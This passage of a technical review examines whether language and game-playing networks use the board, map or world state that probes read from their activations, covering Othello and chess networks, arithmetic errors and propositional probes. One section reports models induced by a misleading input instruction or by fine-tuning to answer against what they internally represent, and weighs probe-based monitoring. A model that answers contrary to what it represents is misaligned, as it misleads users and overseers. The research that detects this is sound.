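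| Training data for the probe | Middle layer | Top layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The model's own probability for its answer, which needs no probe, scored 0.57 throughout. Stacey and colleagues also found that linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same dataset. The activations therefore still contained the information on the unfamiliar data, but encoded it differently.

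These probes estimate how likely a model is to be right, and nobody has shown that board probes degrade in the same way. But the result makes it risky to conclude that a network no longer represents the board correctly just because a probe misreads it. The risk seems greater for a probe on the last layer, which lost more accuracy here than one on a middle layer.

A probe's score can also fall because of the data, even if the probe and the network work as well as before. *How High Is 0.6?* trained networks to combine the results of several noisy studies and then changed the balance between the sources of noise. The largest network's probe score for the total weight of the evidence fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of this fall came from the data, because the best score any method could reach fell from 0.82 to 0.47. Board games don't have this problem, since the moves always determine the board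 exactly. If a board probe does worse in strange positions, either the network's representation of the board has got worse or the probe no longer reads it correctly.

The same experiment gives an example of output getting worse while the readable state holds up. The probe recovered 78% of the available information before the change and 82% after it, measured above what simple inputs already predict. Meanwhile, the network's prediction error rose from within 3% of an ideal calculation's error to more than twice that error. (The ideal calculation knew how much the studies really differed, which the network had to infer, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the network.)

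### How often is the whole board right?

The best linear probe on the Othello network classifies 99.6% of squares correctly, the same share as Karvonen's best chess probe, so independent errors would again leave about 77% of boards completely right. The probe gets an average of 64 × 0.004, or 0.256, squares wrong per board. If boards with any error have $k$ wrong squares on average, the share of boards with errors is $0.256/k$. Since $k$ is at least 1, at least 74.4% of boards must be completely right, whether or not the errors are independent. The estimate of 77% is therefore close to the worst case. If boards with errors had four wrong squares on average, 93.6% of boards would be completely right.

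Othello errors almost certainly cluster. A single move can flip a whole line of discs, so a network that misses the flip gets several neighbouring squares wrong at once. The probe's accuracy also falls towards the end of the game, which concentrates the errors in late positions. The true figure for the Othello network is therefore probably well above 77%, although the arithmetic doesn't show by how much.

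Measured rates would be better, and Nanda and colleagues come close to giving them. They checked at every layer whether the probe got all 64 squares right, but they chart the results by move number and give no overall percentage. The share of positions in which the probe does not get the whole board right at any layer grows towards the end of the game.

### Legal moves that appear before the board

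If the network works out the board and then derives the legal moves from it, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this in the Othello network trained on random games. For each position, they found the first layer at which the probe classified every square correctly. They also found the first layer at which the highest-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones, by applying the network's final step, which turns activations into move scores, to each layer's activations.

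From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came before the board, and did so more often as the game went on. This could have been because the test required a perfect board, even though one wrong square in a distant corner rarely affects a move. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test, first requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct, and then only the smallest set of squares needed to make each legal move legal. The legal moves still often came before the board in endgames.

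The next table shows the probe's accuracy and the share of top-ranked moves that are illegal at each layer, averaged over all stages of the game. The third column shows the share of boards the probe would get entirely right if its errors were independent across squares.

| Layer | Squares right (%) | Whole boards right, if errors are independent (%) | Top move illegal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 0.2 | 21.5 |
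| 2 | 94.8 | 3 | 15.2 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 16 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 33 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 53 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 68 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 77 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 73 | 0.1 |

After one layer, the top-ranked move is legal almost four times out of five, although the probe misreads about six squares per board. Naming one legal move is much easier than listing them all, and it requires reading only one line of discs correctly. Still, the rate of illegal top-ranked moves falls from 21.5% to 0.1% as the probe's reading of the board improves, as expected if later layers use the board to correct a rough first guess.

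Shortcuts should work best late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may combine whether a square is empty with a simple feature, such as whether the player's own discs surround it. They can't tell whether the network makes little use of the board in endgames because a shortcut is enough, or uses a shortcut because the board is hard to compute.

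The moves also get worse late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the total probability this network gives to illegal moves rises with the move number, up to 7.1% at move 58. If the network had completely replaced the board with shortcuts, a less accurate board should have little effect on its moves. The decline in both is therefore consistent with the network still relying partly on the board, but longer histories could independently make it harder to track the board and to choose legal moves.

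### What an edit proves

When researchers change the encoded board and the network's moves change to match, they have shown that changing this record is enough to change the output. They have not shown that the network normally depends on it alone. The difference is easiest to see in a toy network that judges each move by two routes. Let the score of a move be

$$z = a\,b + c\,h,$$

where $b$ is +1 if the move is legal on the encoded board and −1 if it is not. The number $h$ gives the verdict of a shortcut that doesn't use the board, and the weights $a$ and $c$ are both positive. The network allows the move if $z$ is positive. In ordinary positions the two verdicts agree, so the moves give no hint of which route matters more.

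Suppose that $a = 1$ and $c = 3$, so the shortcut supplies three-quarters of the score. A researcher edits the encoded board to make a legal move illegal. If the edit changes $b$ from 1 to −1, the score is −1 + 3 = 2, and the network still allows the move. But a stronger edit that pushes $b$ to −4 gives −4 + 3 = −1, and the network now rejects it. A strong enough edit can therefore make the encoded board seem to determine the network's output, even though it normally supplies only a quarter of the score.

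The researchers chose the strength of the Othello and chess edits, so those edits could have succeeded through shortcuts of this kind. Transplanting the board from a real position avoids the problem, because the new values are no larger than those that occur naturally. Hazineh and colleagues made transplants in their own Othello network, and these worked best early in the game. This could be because the network relies less on the board in endgames.

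Nanda and colleagues' stronger edits still worked in endgames. On 1,000 positions after move 30, they left 0.112 errors per case, compared with 1.988 with no edit. The network's final move predictions therefore respond to the board representation even at a stage when earlier layers have often already computed the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may have several circuits for choosing moves, or that it may make a quick guess in early layers and refine it later using the board. They didn't separately test the positions in which the network computed the moves before the board, so the edits may have worked mainly where it computed the board in time to use it.

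The moves also changed only when the edits covered enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Each layer adds to the activations without erasing what earlier layers wrote, so the old board may remain available, or the network may repair its computation after an edit. Either way, an edit at one layer can fail even in a network that relies heavily on the board, because the network can read the board at more than one layer.

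### The case against reliance in chess networks

Balogh and Jelasity test this without editing activations. One of their opponents always plays the move after which the probe misreads the board most badly. If the network chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this opponent should cause many failures. Against the network trained on 10 million random games with the next-move objective, it caused failures in 54.1% of games, compared with 67.3% for an opponent that played at random. Against the Lichess network with the same objective, it caused failures in about 6% of games, compared with 10.7% for random play. The opponent did increase the probe's errors, so its lower rates cannot be explained by a failure to mislead the probe.

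A second test compares directions in the final activation vector $x$. Balogh and Jelasity calculated how $x$ would have to change to reduce the probe's error, and how it would have to change to reduce the error of the next-move prediction:

$$g_B = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_B, \qquad g_{NT} = \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{NT}.$$

In all 24 networks, the cosine similarity of these two gradients, averaged over 10,000 games, was between 0 and 0.034. A value of 0 means the gradients are perpendicular. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the probe and the move prediction rely on independent parts of the representation.

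Training with a probe also helped little. In the Lichess network with the next-move objective, it raised the probe's accuracy from 97.0% to almost 100%, but the legal-move rate on test games went from 99.85% to 99.83%. If a poor representation of the board had been limiting the network's performance, one would expect a larger effect.

Finally, Balogh and Jelasity looked at the illegal moves that the probe-misleading opponent provoked. If a network applies the rules correctly to a wrong board, its illegal moves should be legal on that board. For the Lichess network with the next-move objective, only 19.3% of the illegal moves were legal on the board that the probe read. The table's caption defines the figure this way, but the paper's text says that it counts moves that are also illegal on the probed board. The caption must be right, because Balogh and Jelasity treat a low figure as evidence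 that the opponent did not succeed by misleading the probe, and the text's definition would not support that conclusion.

They also compared the moves that are legal on the probed board with the moves to which the network gives a probability of at least 1%. In networks trained with a probe and the next-move objective, the first set matched the truly legal moves almost perfectly, but the second matched them much less well. This is weak evidence for networks trained on curated games, because they also give a low probability to legal moves that are bad. In networks trained on random games, the second set matched the legal moves more closely.

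### How well does this evidence hold up?

Most of these tests depend on probes that read the last layer, which is a poor place to test whether the network uses the board. Earlier layers could already have applied the rules, and the only remaining step is to turn the activations into scores. In Hazineh and colleagues' Othello network, for example, editing the last two layers had no visible effect, although the board was still readable there. Cruz saw a related pattern in Leela Chess Zero, where the accuracy of probes for future moves rose from layer to layer and then fell sharply at the last one, probably because the output stage doesn't use that information.

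The gradient test has this weakness in its plainest form. The network's final step computes scores $Ux$, where $U$ is a table of weights, and applies softmax to get a vector of probabilities $p$. With $y$ as the target, the gradient is

$$g_{NT} = U^{\top}(p - y).$$

This gradient combines the directions that the final step reads, and the probe's gradient combines those that the probe reads. The test therefore checks whether the final step reads moves from the same directions that the probe uses to read the board. There is no reason to expect this, because a network that uses the board to compute a move can write the result in a new direction, and the final step then needs only that result.

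Two gradients in a space with many dimensions are also nearly perpendicular by default. The cosine similarity of two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036, so small values are not evidence that training has kept the board and the moves apart. An average can also hide strong links, because positive values in some positions can cancel negative ones in others. The highest average, 0.034 for the Lichess network, is too large to be chance, because the mean over 10,000 random pairs should lie within about 0.001 of zero. It indicates a weak link between the two gradients but gives almost no information about what happened in earlier layers.

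The probe-misleading opponent's poor results also need correcting for game length, because they count games. Games against this opponent were often much shorter, so the network had fewer chances to make an illegal move. The next table makes this correction for networks trained on random games, assuming that the network makes half of the moves after the opening.

| Network | Random opponent: games with an illegal move (%) | Illegal per 100 network moves | Probe-misleading opponent: games with an illegal move (%) | Illegal per 100 network moves |
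|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 games, next-move | 60.9 | 1.5 | 70.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 million games, next-move | 29.8 | 0.6 | 38.5 | 2.2 |
| 10 million games, next-move | 9.3 | 0.17 | 13.4 | 0.61 |
| 10 million games, all-moves | 6.2 | 0.09 | 14.8 | 0.26 |

Measured this way, the probe-misleading opponent is stronger than random play against all 12 networks trained on random games, with an illegal-move rate 1.2 to 3.5 times as high. This undermines the argument that the causal link must be weak because the opponent is weak, at least for these networks. But it doesn't prove that the networks use the probed board, because positions that confuse a probe are often unusual, and unusual positions may be hard for the network for other reasons. In the network trained on 10 million games with the next-move objective, the opponent that plays the moves to which the network assigns the lowest probability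 caused 0.53 illegal moves per 100, nearly as many as the 0.61 in the table for the probe-misleading opponent.

The 19.3% figure is based on at most about 60 illegal moves, because the opponent beat the Lichess network in about 6% of 1,000 games and some of those failures may have been false endings. With so few moves, the true share could be ten percentage points higher or lower. The share also depends on the probe's accuracy. If a probe read every square correctly, no illegal move could be legal on the probed board, whether or not the network used that board. This may be why the share is generally higher for networks trained on small datasets, whose probes are less accurate, and only 2.3% for the Lichess network trained with a probe and the next-move objective.

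However, one comparison supports Balogh and Jelasity. On ordinary test games, the separately trained probe on the Lichess network misreads 3% of squares, or about two per position. This error rate is low partly because many squares are empty. On squares that hold a piece, or that the probe labels as occupied, it is right only 91.8% of the time. Yet the network makes just one illegal move in about 650. A player who misread two squares in every position would surely make illegal moves more often, so the network can't be choosing its moves from exactly the board that this probe reads.

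That is still compatible with a more accurate board in the middle layers. Karvonen trained chess networks on the same collection of Lichess games, although with a different notation, and the best linear probes misread 0.4 to 0.9% of squares. Karvonen's probes labelled pieces as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Balogh and Jelasity labelled them by fixed colour, and linear probes had failed to recover the Othello board with labels of that kind. Balogh and Jelasity's choice of labels and layer may therefore account for much of the gap.

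The small benefit of joint training has a similar explanation. The added probe reads the last layer, so the training makes the network keep a readable board there. If the middle layers already had a good board, a copy in the last layer would add little. The same training also made the network somewhat more reliable after random openings, which suggests that learning the board has something to do with choosing moves.

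Balogh and Jelasity show that their last-layer probes are a poor guide to the network's moves. Their tests included no interventions, so they cannot support the conclusion that the extracted board has no causal role. Karvonen's edits show that a chess network's moves can follow its encoded board, but not how much its ordinary play depends on that board.

### An experiment that could reconcile the results

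No one has yet applied both approaches to the same network. Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess network would be a good place to start, with linear probes fitted at all 12 layers and pieces labelled relative to the player to move. The researcher would then transplant the board representation from one real position into another at each layer. The layer to study would be the one where the network's moves follow the new board most closely, even if a probe scores higher at another layer.

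Only removing board information can show whether the network needs it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a linear probe at the end of layer 5 read the Othello board with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then deleted from the activations the two directions that distinguish the three possible contents of a square. A newly trained probe scored only 33%, from which they conclude that the network has no second linear copy of the board at that point. A nonlinear copy could survive the deletion. The 33% figure may weight the three answers equally, since a probe that always answered "empty" should score higher on most boards.

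Removing a whole chessboard this way could also remove almost everything else the network represents. Each square has 13 possible contents and so up to 12 such directions. The 64 squares together have up to 768, which is the full width of Balogh and Jelasity's networks. The directions probably overlap, as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* found in Othello, but it would be safer to remove only those for the few squares that decide whether the network's preferred move is legal. A control would remove the same number of directions for squares that don't affect the move.

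If the network relies on its board representation, removing the relevant squares from it should cause many more illegal moves than removing irrelevant ones. If the network mostly uses shortcuts, the two removals should have similar effects, even though transplants can change the move. Running the test separately on familiar games, random openings and endgames would show whether reliance varies with the position. For example, a network might use shortcuts in familiar openings and the board elsewhere, which an average over ordinary games would hide.

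The last step would repeat the game against the opponent that misleads the probe, with a probe on the layer where the transplants worked best. It should compare the network's illegal moves per move played with those against an opponent that reaches equally unusual positions without misleading the probe. A higher rate against the first opponent would suggest that errors in the board the probe reads lead to errors in play. If the rates were equal, and removing the relevant squares had also made little difference, Balogh and Jelasity's conclusion would be much better supported.

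## When a model errs, is its internal state wrong or left unused?

When a model makes an illegal move or gives a false answer, it may have represented the situation wrongly and produced output consistent with that error, or it may have represented the situation correctly and produced output that doesn't fit it. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) describes this problem for simple procedural texts. Probes had recovered the world state from language models fairly well, but the models' own predictions suggested that they were "either not capturing the world state or not using it".

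If a model errs because its internal state is wrong, an accurate probe should decode that wrong state, and the output should be consistent with it. Correcting the activations should then correct the output. If the state is right but unused, the probe should decode the correct state while the output contradicts it. The state then needs no correction, but a different prompt or some other change to the activations might correct the output.

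Average scores can't show whether a model's internal state was wrong or unused when it erred. Karvonen's 16-layer chess network makes an illegal move about once in 500 moves, while the best probe on it may misread at least one square on up to a quarter of boards. All of the illegal moves might occur on those boards, or none of them, so a researcher has to check the probe's reading in the positions where the network fails.

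The network may also never assemble the whole state in one place. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects in seven boxes, and probes on the last token did not recover the contents of all the boxes. The model may work out a box's contents only when asked about that box. A probe on the last token would then fail even where the model answers correctly. The probe's score also has to be compared with a suitable baseline, because if the objects are spread evenly, a probe that always answers "not in this box" is right 86% of the time.

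### Sums that a model gets wrong

Addition is a convenient test because the true answer is always known and small models often get it wrong. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and read its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They chose 800 sums so that the model got the first digit of the answer right in half of them. They trained one set of probes to predict the digit the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit.

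In the last layers, the best probes predicted the digit the model would write with about 92% accuracy, and the correct digit with over 90%. The model wrote the correct digit only half the time, so a probe that could read only what the model was about to write would be right only that often. Even if the probes for the correct digit made no mistakes on the sums the model got right, they must have found it in at least 80% of the sums the model got wrong to reach 90% overall.

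This looks like a correct state that the model fails to use, but the probe might have done the addition itself. Sun and colleagues checked this by probing layer 5, where the digits of both input numbers were readable with 88 to 100% accuracy. A probe that could add the numbers from these digits should also have found the sum at that layer, but the sum became readable only much later. They still think it more likely that the activations contain partial, noisy information about the correct answer, which the probe learns to refine, than that the model has a clean representation of it.

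A probe trained on hundreds of correct answers can learn which way the model tends to err and correct for it, while the model's last step makes no such correction. The internal state is then only partly right, and how accurate it appears depends on how much the probe corrects.

Whether the model's internal state is wrong or left unused may not matter for predicting its behaviour. Sun and colleagues compared one probe's reading of the digit the model was about to write with a second probe's reading of the correct digit, and disagreements between them identified wrong answers with more than 90% accuracy. Both readings were needed, because a probe for the true state shows only what the answer should be, and predicting an error also requires knowing what the model will output.

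### Chess games that begin with random moves

The best-known case of apparently unused ability comes from chess. Karvonen had the two chess networks play 5,000 games against Stockfish at level 0, its weakest setting, from the normal starting position, and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. Counting a draw as half a win, the win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7% for the 16-layer network and from 49.6% to 15.7% for the eight-layer one.

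The networks may play worse after random openings because they rely on familiar patterns of play, or because they predict that players who open badly will keep making weak moves. The second explanation is plausible because the networks learned to continue games as their players would, and strong players don't open with random moves. Karvonen ran the probe for player skill on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as games between weak players. This result fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and can only classify players as below 1550 or above 2050 on the Elo rating scale.

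The intervention is stronger evidence. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, and took the difference as a "skill vector":

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{strong}} - \bar{x}_{\text{weak}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v.$$

The networks then played with this vector either added to or subtracted from their activations at every character of the game record. The table gives win rates in per cent.

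| Network and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Adding the vector restores half of the win rate that the 16-layer network lost after random openings. In games from the normal starting position, which is familiar to the network, subtracting the vector lowers the win rate to 11.9%. A shift towards weak play can therefore lower the win rate as much as random openings do, without any failure to track the board.

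The other half of the loss remains unexplained. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a post about the same experiments, Karvonen says that the networks may generalise poorly to unfamiliar games, or that adding a vector may be too crude to bring out all of their ability. The 43.2% is the best result among several settings, but a vector taken from the skill probe instead of from averages gave 42.2%, so the choice of method matters little.

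Random openings might also leave one side in a lost position, but this can't explain the fall. Such positions should favour Stockfish about as often as the network. If they decide a share $q$ of the games, the 16-layer network's expected win rate is

$$69.6\,(1-q) + 50\,q,$$

which never drops below 50%. A reader raised a related worry in the discussion of *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, an earlier post by Karvonen, who then ran a control with two versions of Stockfish. Level 2 beat level 0 at a rate of 81.2% from the normal position, 81.2% after 20 random moves and 77.9% after 40. For two stronger versions, the rate went from 65.5% to 72.8% and 67.5%. The stronger version always played white, which might have helped it in random positions, but nothing in these figures resembles a fall from 70% to 17%.

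A network that imitates weak players should lose more games, but it should not make more illegal moves, because weak players' recorded games contain only legal ones. The higher failure rates that Balogh and Jelasity found after random openings therefore need another explanation, except where their network wrongly predicted that a player would resign. Karvonen reports only that the vector was kept weak enough for more than 98% of moves to stay legal. If each move had a 98% chance of being legal and errors were independent, a network would play 40 moves without an illegal one in fewer than half of its games.

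The experiment also does not show whether the networks represented the random boards correctly. Karvonen measured the accuracy of the board probes on human games that the networks had not seen, but not on games with random openings. The same reader asked how confident the board readings were after 20 random moves and whether they recovered later in the game. Measuring this would take little work, since the networks and probes are public. Some new probes should be trained on games with random openings, because a probe trained only on human games might misread a board that the network represents correctly.

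Until then, the wins are the best evidence about the network's internal board. A network with a badly wrong board would be unlikely to beat even a weak engine, and the skill vector contains no information about where the pieces are in a particular game. So in the games that the vector turned into wins, the network probably already had a usable board but had been choosing weak moves. This reasoning does not apply to the games it still lost.

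### Statements about a text, read from the activations

In general language models, probes can target the situation a text describes instead of the state of a board. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, gave the 13-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 short texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. They aimed to recover all six facts from the model's activations as statements, such as "Carol lives in Italy", and compare them with the model's answers to questions.

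With dozens of possible names and countries, one probe per statement would be impractical, so the method builds statements from parts. Simple linear probes first detect which names, countries, occupations and foods the text mentions, and at which tokens. The remaining task is to work out who goes with what. Earlier research had found that the activations at the name $E_k$ and at the attribute $A_k$ that belongs to it split into two components:

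$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(E_k) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(A_k) + b_A(k).$$

The $f$ components record which name or country it is. The $b$ components act as tags that link a name to its own attributes.

To find the directions that hold the tags, Feng and colleagues first moved both people's tags to their midpoint, so the model had to guess which of the two countries each person lived in. Next, they calculated which pairs of small changes, one at a name and one at a country, would make the model answer correctly again. About 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When they swapped the activations of two names within these dimensions, the model swapped the two people's countries in its answers, so it does use the tags. The probe assigns each attribute to the name whose tag matches it best.

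They fitted the probes on sentences from a simple template and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model's answers contradict the text, in one case by putting a misleading instruction in the input and in another by training the model further to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Overlap in the table is the number of statements that appear in both the true set and the recovered set, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns give the share of texts for which all six statements were right.

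| Text | Overlap, model's answers | Overlap, probe | All right, model's answers | All right, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Template, misleading instruction | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| Stories, misleading instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Spanish, misleading instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
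| Spanish, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.09 |

A probe that detected every word but guessed who it belonged to would get three of the six statements right on average, an overlap of about 0.33 (three shared statements out of nine). Feng and colleagues measured the same overlap when they replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones. The probe's 0.68 on the model trained to answer wrongly is therefore well above guessing. Even on ordinary stories, though, the probe recovered all six statements only 55% of the time, while the model's answers were all correct in 93% of cases.

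Feng and colleagues conclude that language models often represent the input faithfully but decode it unfaithfully. The two kinds of manipulation are weak evidence that this happens in ordinary errors. A model instructed or trained to answer wrongly has to avoid the right answer, and the surest way to do that is to work it out first. An overlap of 0.00 suggests that the model did this, and so probably used its internal state, because a model that guessed among the possible answers would occasionally be right.

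In their last test, Feng and colleagues studied something closer to an unintended error. The texts stated the occupation and gender of two people, and the model had to give the gender of one of them. Its answers were less accurate when the text went against stereotype. The probe's readings showed the same bias, but significantly less. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias enters twice, once when the model links people to attributes and again when it uses those links to answer. If so, these errors come partly from a wrong internal state and partly from the model's failure to use that state fully, and a monitor that relied on the probe would catch only some of them.

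The method also covers only small worlds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such probes can't reveal a statement nobody anticipated, because researchers must list the possible names and attributes beforehand. In texts about three people, the tags of the second and third were hard to tell apart. The facts in the texts never change, whereas the main difficulty in a game is keeping track of changes.

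Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, found more support for the view that the state itself is often wrong. They used texts that describe structures such as family trees and metro maps. Their probe looks for a projection of the activations in which related items lie close together and the direction between two items shows how they are related. Across 500 structures, Llama 3.1 8B tended to give a lower score to the correct answer to a question about the structure when the probe's error was larger.

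The probe also did worse as the structures grew. Adding two stations to the metro maps cut its score for the type of relation by more than half. Diego-Simón and colleagues describe the probe's errors as a partial diagnostic of the model's reasoning, and a correlation supports no stronger claim. They adjusted for the overall difficulty of each structure, but some relations within a structure may be harder both to represent and to answer questions about.

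### Can bad behaviour refute a world model?

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, a 2025 ICML workshop paper, notes that studies of activations credit Othello networks with robust world models, while behavioural tests cast doubt on this. It argues that bad behaviour alone does not prove that a model lacks a robust world model. It places the burden of proof on anyone who makes that claim, who must either examine the model's activations or explain why the test brought out everything the model can do.

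Karvonen's games support this argument. Someone who had seen only the 16.7% win rate could have concluded that the network had learned little about chess outside familiar openings. The skill vector added no new knowledge to the network, yet it showed that this conclusion was at least half wrong. The taxi networks are another example. All three failed the compression test, but Beckmann and colleagues found a largely accurate map inside only one of them. Their similar failures had different causes, which the test alone could not have revealed.

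One could reply that a state that never affects behaviour cannot help predict it. If two networks give the same output for every input, but only one contains a board state that a probe can read, finding that state gives no reason to predict different behaviour from them. For a passenger or a chess opponent, a network that doesn't use its map or board is as unreliable as a network without one.

The reply is right about an unchanged network that runs only on the inputs in question. But developers change their models through further training, new prompts or edits to the activations, and an unused state may predict which changes will help. This bears on the paper's stated aim of predicting the future capabilities of AI systems. If a network represents the board correctly but plays weak moves, a small adjustment such as the skill vector might be enough, whereas a network that represents the board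 wrongly would need to learn to track it.

The demand for a test that brings out everything a model can do is harder to defend. Nobody can rule out a better prompt or vector, so a defender of the world model could dismiss any failure as insufficiently elicited. It would be fairer to ask critics to name the prompts and conditions under which the model failed, and to ask defenders to name and try a change that would make the hidden state show in the output. Karvonen tried such a change for playing strength and recovered half of the loss.

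### Chess positions that general-purpose models write out

Outside researchers can't see the activations of many of the most widely used models. OpenAI has not released the weights of GPT-4o, for example. Researchers can still ask it to write the state down. *Tracking World States with Language Models* took 10,000 human games from Lichess, cut each one off after 5 to 50 moves, and had GPT-4o convert each move list into a FEN description of the position.

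The study tests the position GPT-4o wrote by playing four random moves that are legal from it and checking whether the same moves are legal from the real position. Counting correct squares would be misleading, because a position missing one king has 63 of 64 squares right but is impossible in chess. The share of sequences that passed fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If each move in a sequence is equally likely to pass, about 88% of single moves passed in the shortest games ($0.6^{1/4}$) and 35% in the longest.

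The study also reports that the probability of a legal next move stayed near one. If that refers to moves GPT-4o would play itself, the model could continue a game legally from a position it couldn't write down, and its written position would be a poor guide to whatever it uses to choose moves. But the study describes no test in which GPT-4o chose moves. If it refers to the first of the four random moves, it is hard to reconcile with a share of 0.015, because each of the other three moves would then have to pass only about a quarter of the time.

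PGN2FEN, a separate benchmark that sets models the same task, supports a similar conclusion. *ChessQA* (2025), a collection of chess questions for language models, reports that PGN2FEN exposes failures to reconstruct the position and follow the rules over long games. Both tests check only the final position. Walker and Lyons require the networks they train to give the complete position after every move. This would also help diagnose errors, because it shows at which move the state first goes wrong and whether the error later spreads.

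Another way to separate the diagnoses is to give the model the correct position and see whether the errors stop. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), language models played whole games and could normally look at the board and request a list of legal moves. When the researchers supplied the position in FEN and withdrew the list, performance fell by almost 30% for Grok 3 Mini and almost 10% for o4-mini, both set to low reasoning effort. The models didn't have to reconstruct the position from earlier moves, so the drop can't be due to tracking errors and instead reflects trouble working out which moves are legal.

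A model given the correct position may still represent it incorrectly in its activations. In the same study, o4-mini did 15% better with a board drawn in plain text characters than with one drawn in chess symbols, and a further 6.7% better with FEN. All three formats give the position of every piece, so part of the difficulty must lie in reading the position rather than using it.

When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text can sometimes show whether its state was wrong or unused. If the model writes out the position before choosing a move, that text becomes part of its later input, so it no longer has to reconstruct the board from the move list each time. An error in the written board can also carry over into later steps. A researcher can check the written board against the real one, and the move against both. An illegal move that is legal on the written board points to a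 wrong state, while one that is illegal on a correctly written board points to a failure to use it. This test needs no probe, unlike Balogh and Jelasity's, which checked illegal moves against the board their probe read.

A model may write down one board position but choose its move based on something else. Users who can edit the reasoning can test this by moving a piece in the written position and checking whether the model's move changes to fit. Even if it does, the model may also be relying on other information. Edits to the activations have the same limitation.

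Written reasoning doesn't remove the need for probes either. Sun and colleagues also had Gemma solve word problems in steps written as equations, and probes trained on plain sums still recognised wrong steps with more than 80% accuracy. When they asked the model to reconsider the steps the probes flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones without introducing errors into the correct ones. If the correct results had already been available in the activations, one might expect a second attempt to recover more of them.

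This comparison was possible because Gemma's weights are public, as are those of the Llama and Tulu models. Outside researchers can't make it for GPT-4o, o4-mini or Grok 3 Mini, so they have to rely on the positions those models write out. *Tracking World States with Language Models* treats a correctly written position as strong evidence that a model has tracked the game, but it does not treat a wrong one as proof that the model hasn't, because the model may have failed only at the formatting.

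## What do the maps and dates found in language models predict about their answers?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked in the Llama-2 models for a map of the world and a timeline. They gave the models names such as "Los Angeles" or "Cleopatra" and trained probes to predict where each place is or when each person died.

### Reading coordinates from a name

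Gurnee and Tegmark built six datasets. Three contain places in the world, the United States and New York City, including towns, buildings and natural features. The other three contain historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020; and *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020.

They ran each name through a model and stored the activations at its last token. Let $A$ be a table with one row of activations per name, and $Y$ the true coordinates or dates. The probe is the table of weights

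$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - AW\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

This is ridge regression, a linear probe that outputs a number instead of a class. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second term penalises large weights, because a probe with 4,096 to 8,192 weights per coordinate could otherwise memorise much of its training data.

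The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The table shows scores on names that were not in the probe's training data, for probes applied 60% of the way through each model's layers.

| Dataset | Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
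| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

A high $R^2$ makes the errors look smaller than they are. The root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true values, so the error is 30% of the standard deviation for the best world score and 80% for the best New York score.

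Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. On the largest model, nonlinear probes scored at most 0.015 higher than linear ones, and they scored lower on the New York data. The Pythia models, which were trained on much less text, scored lower than Llama-2.

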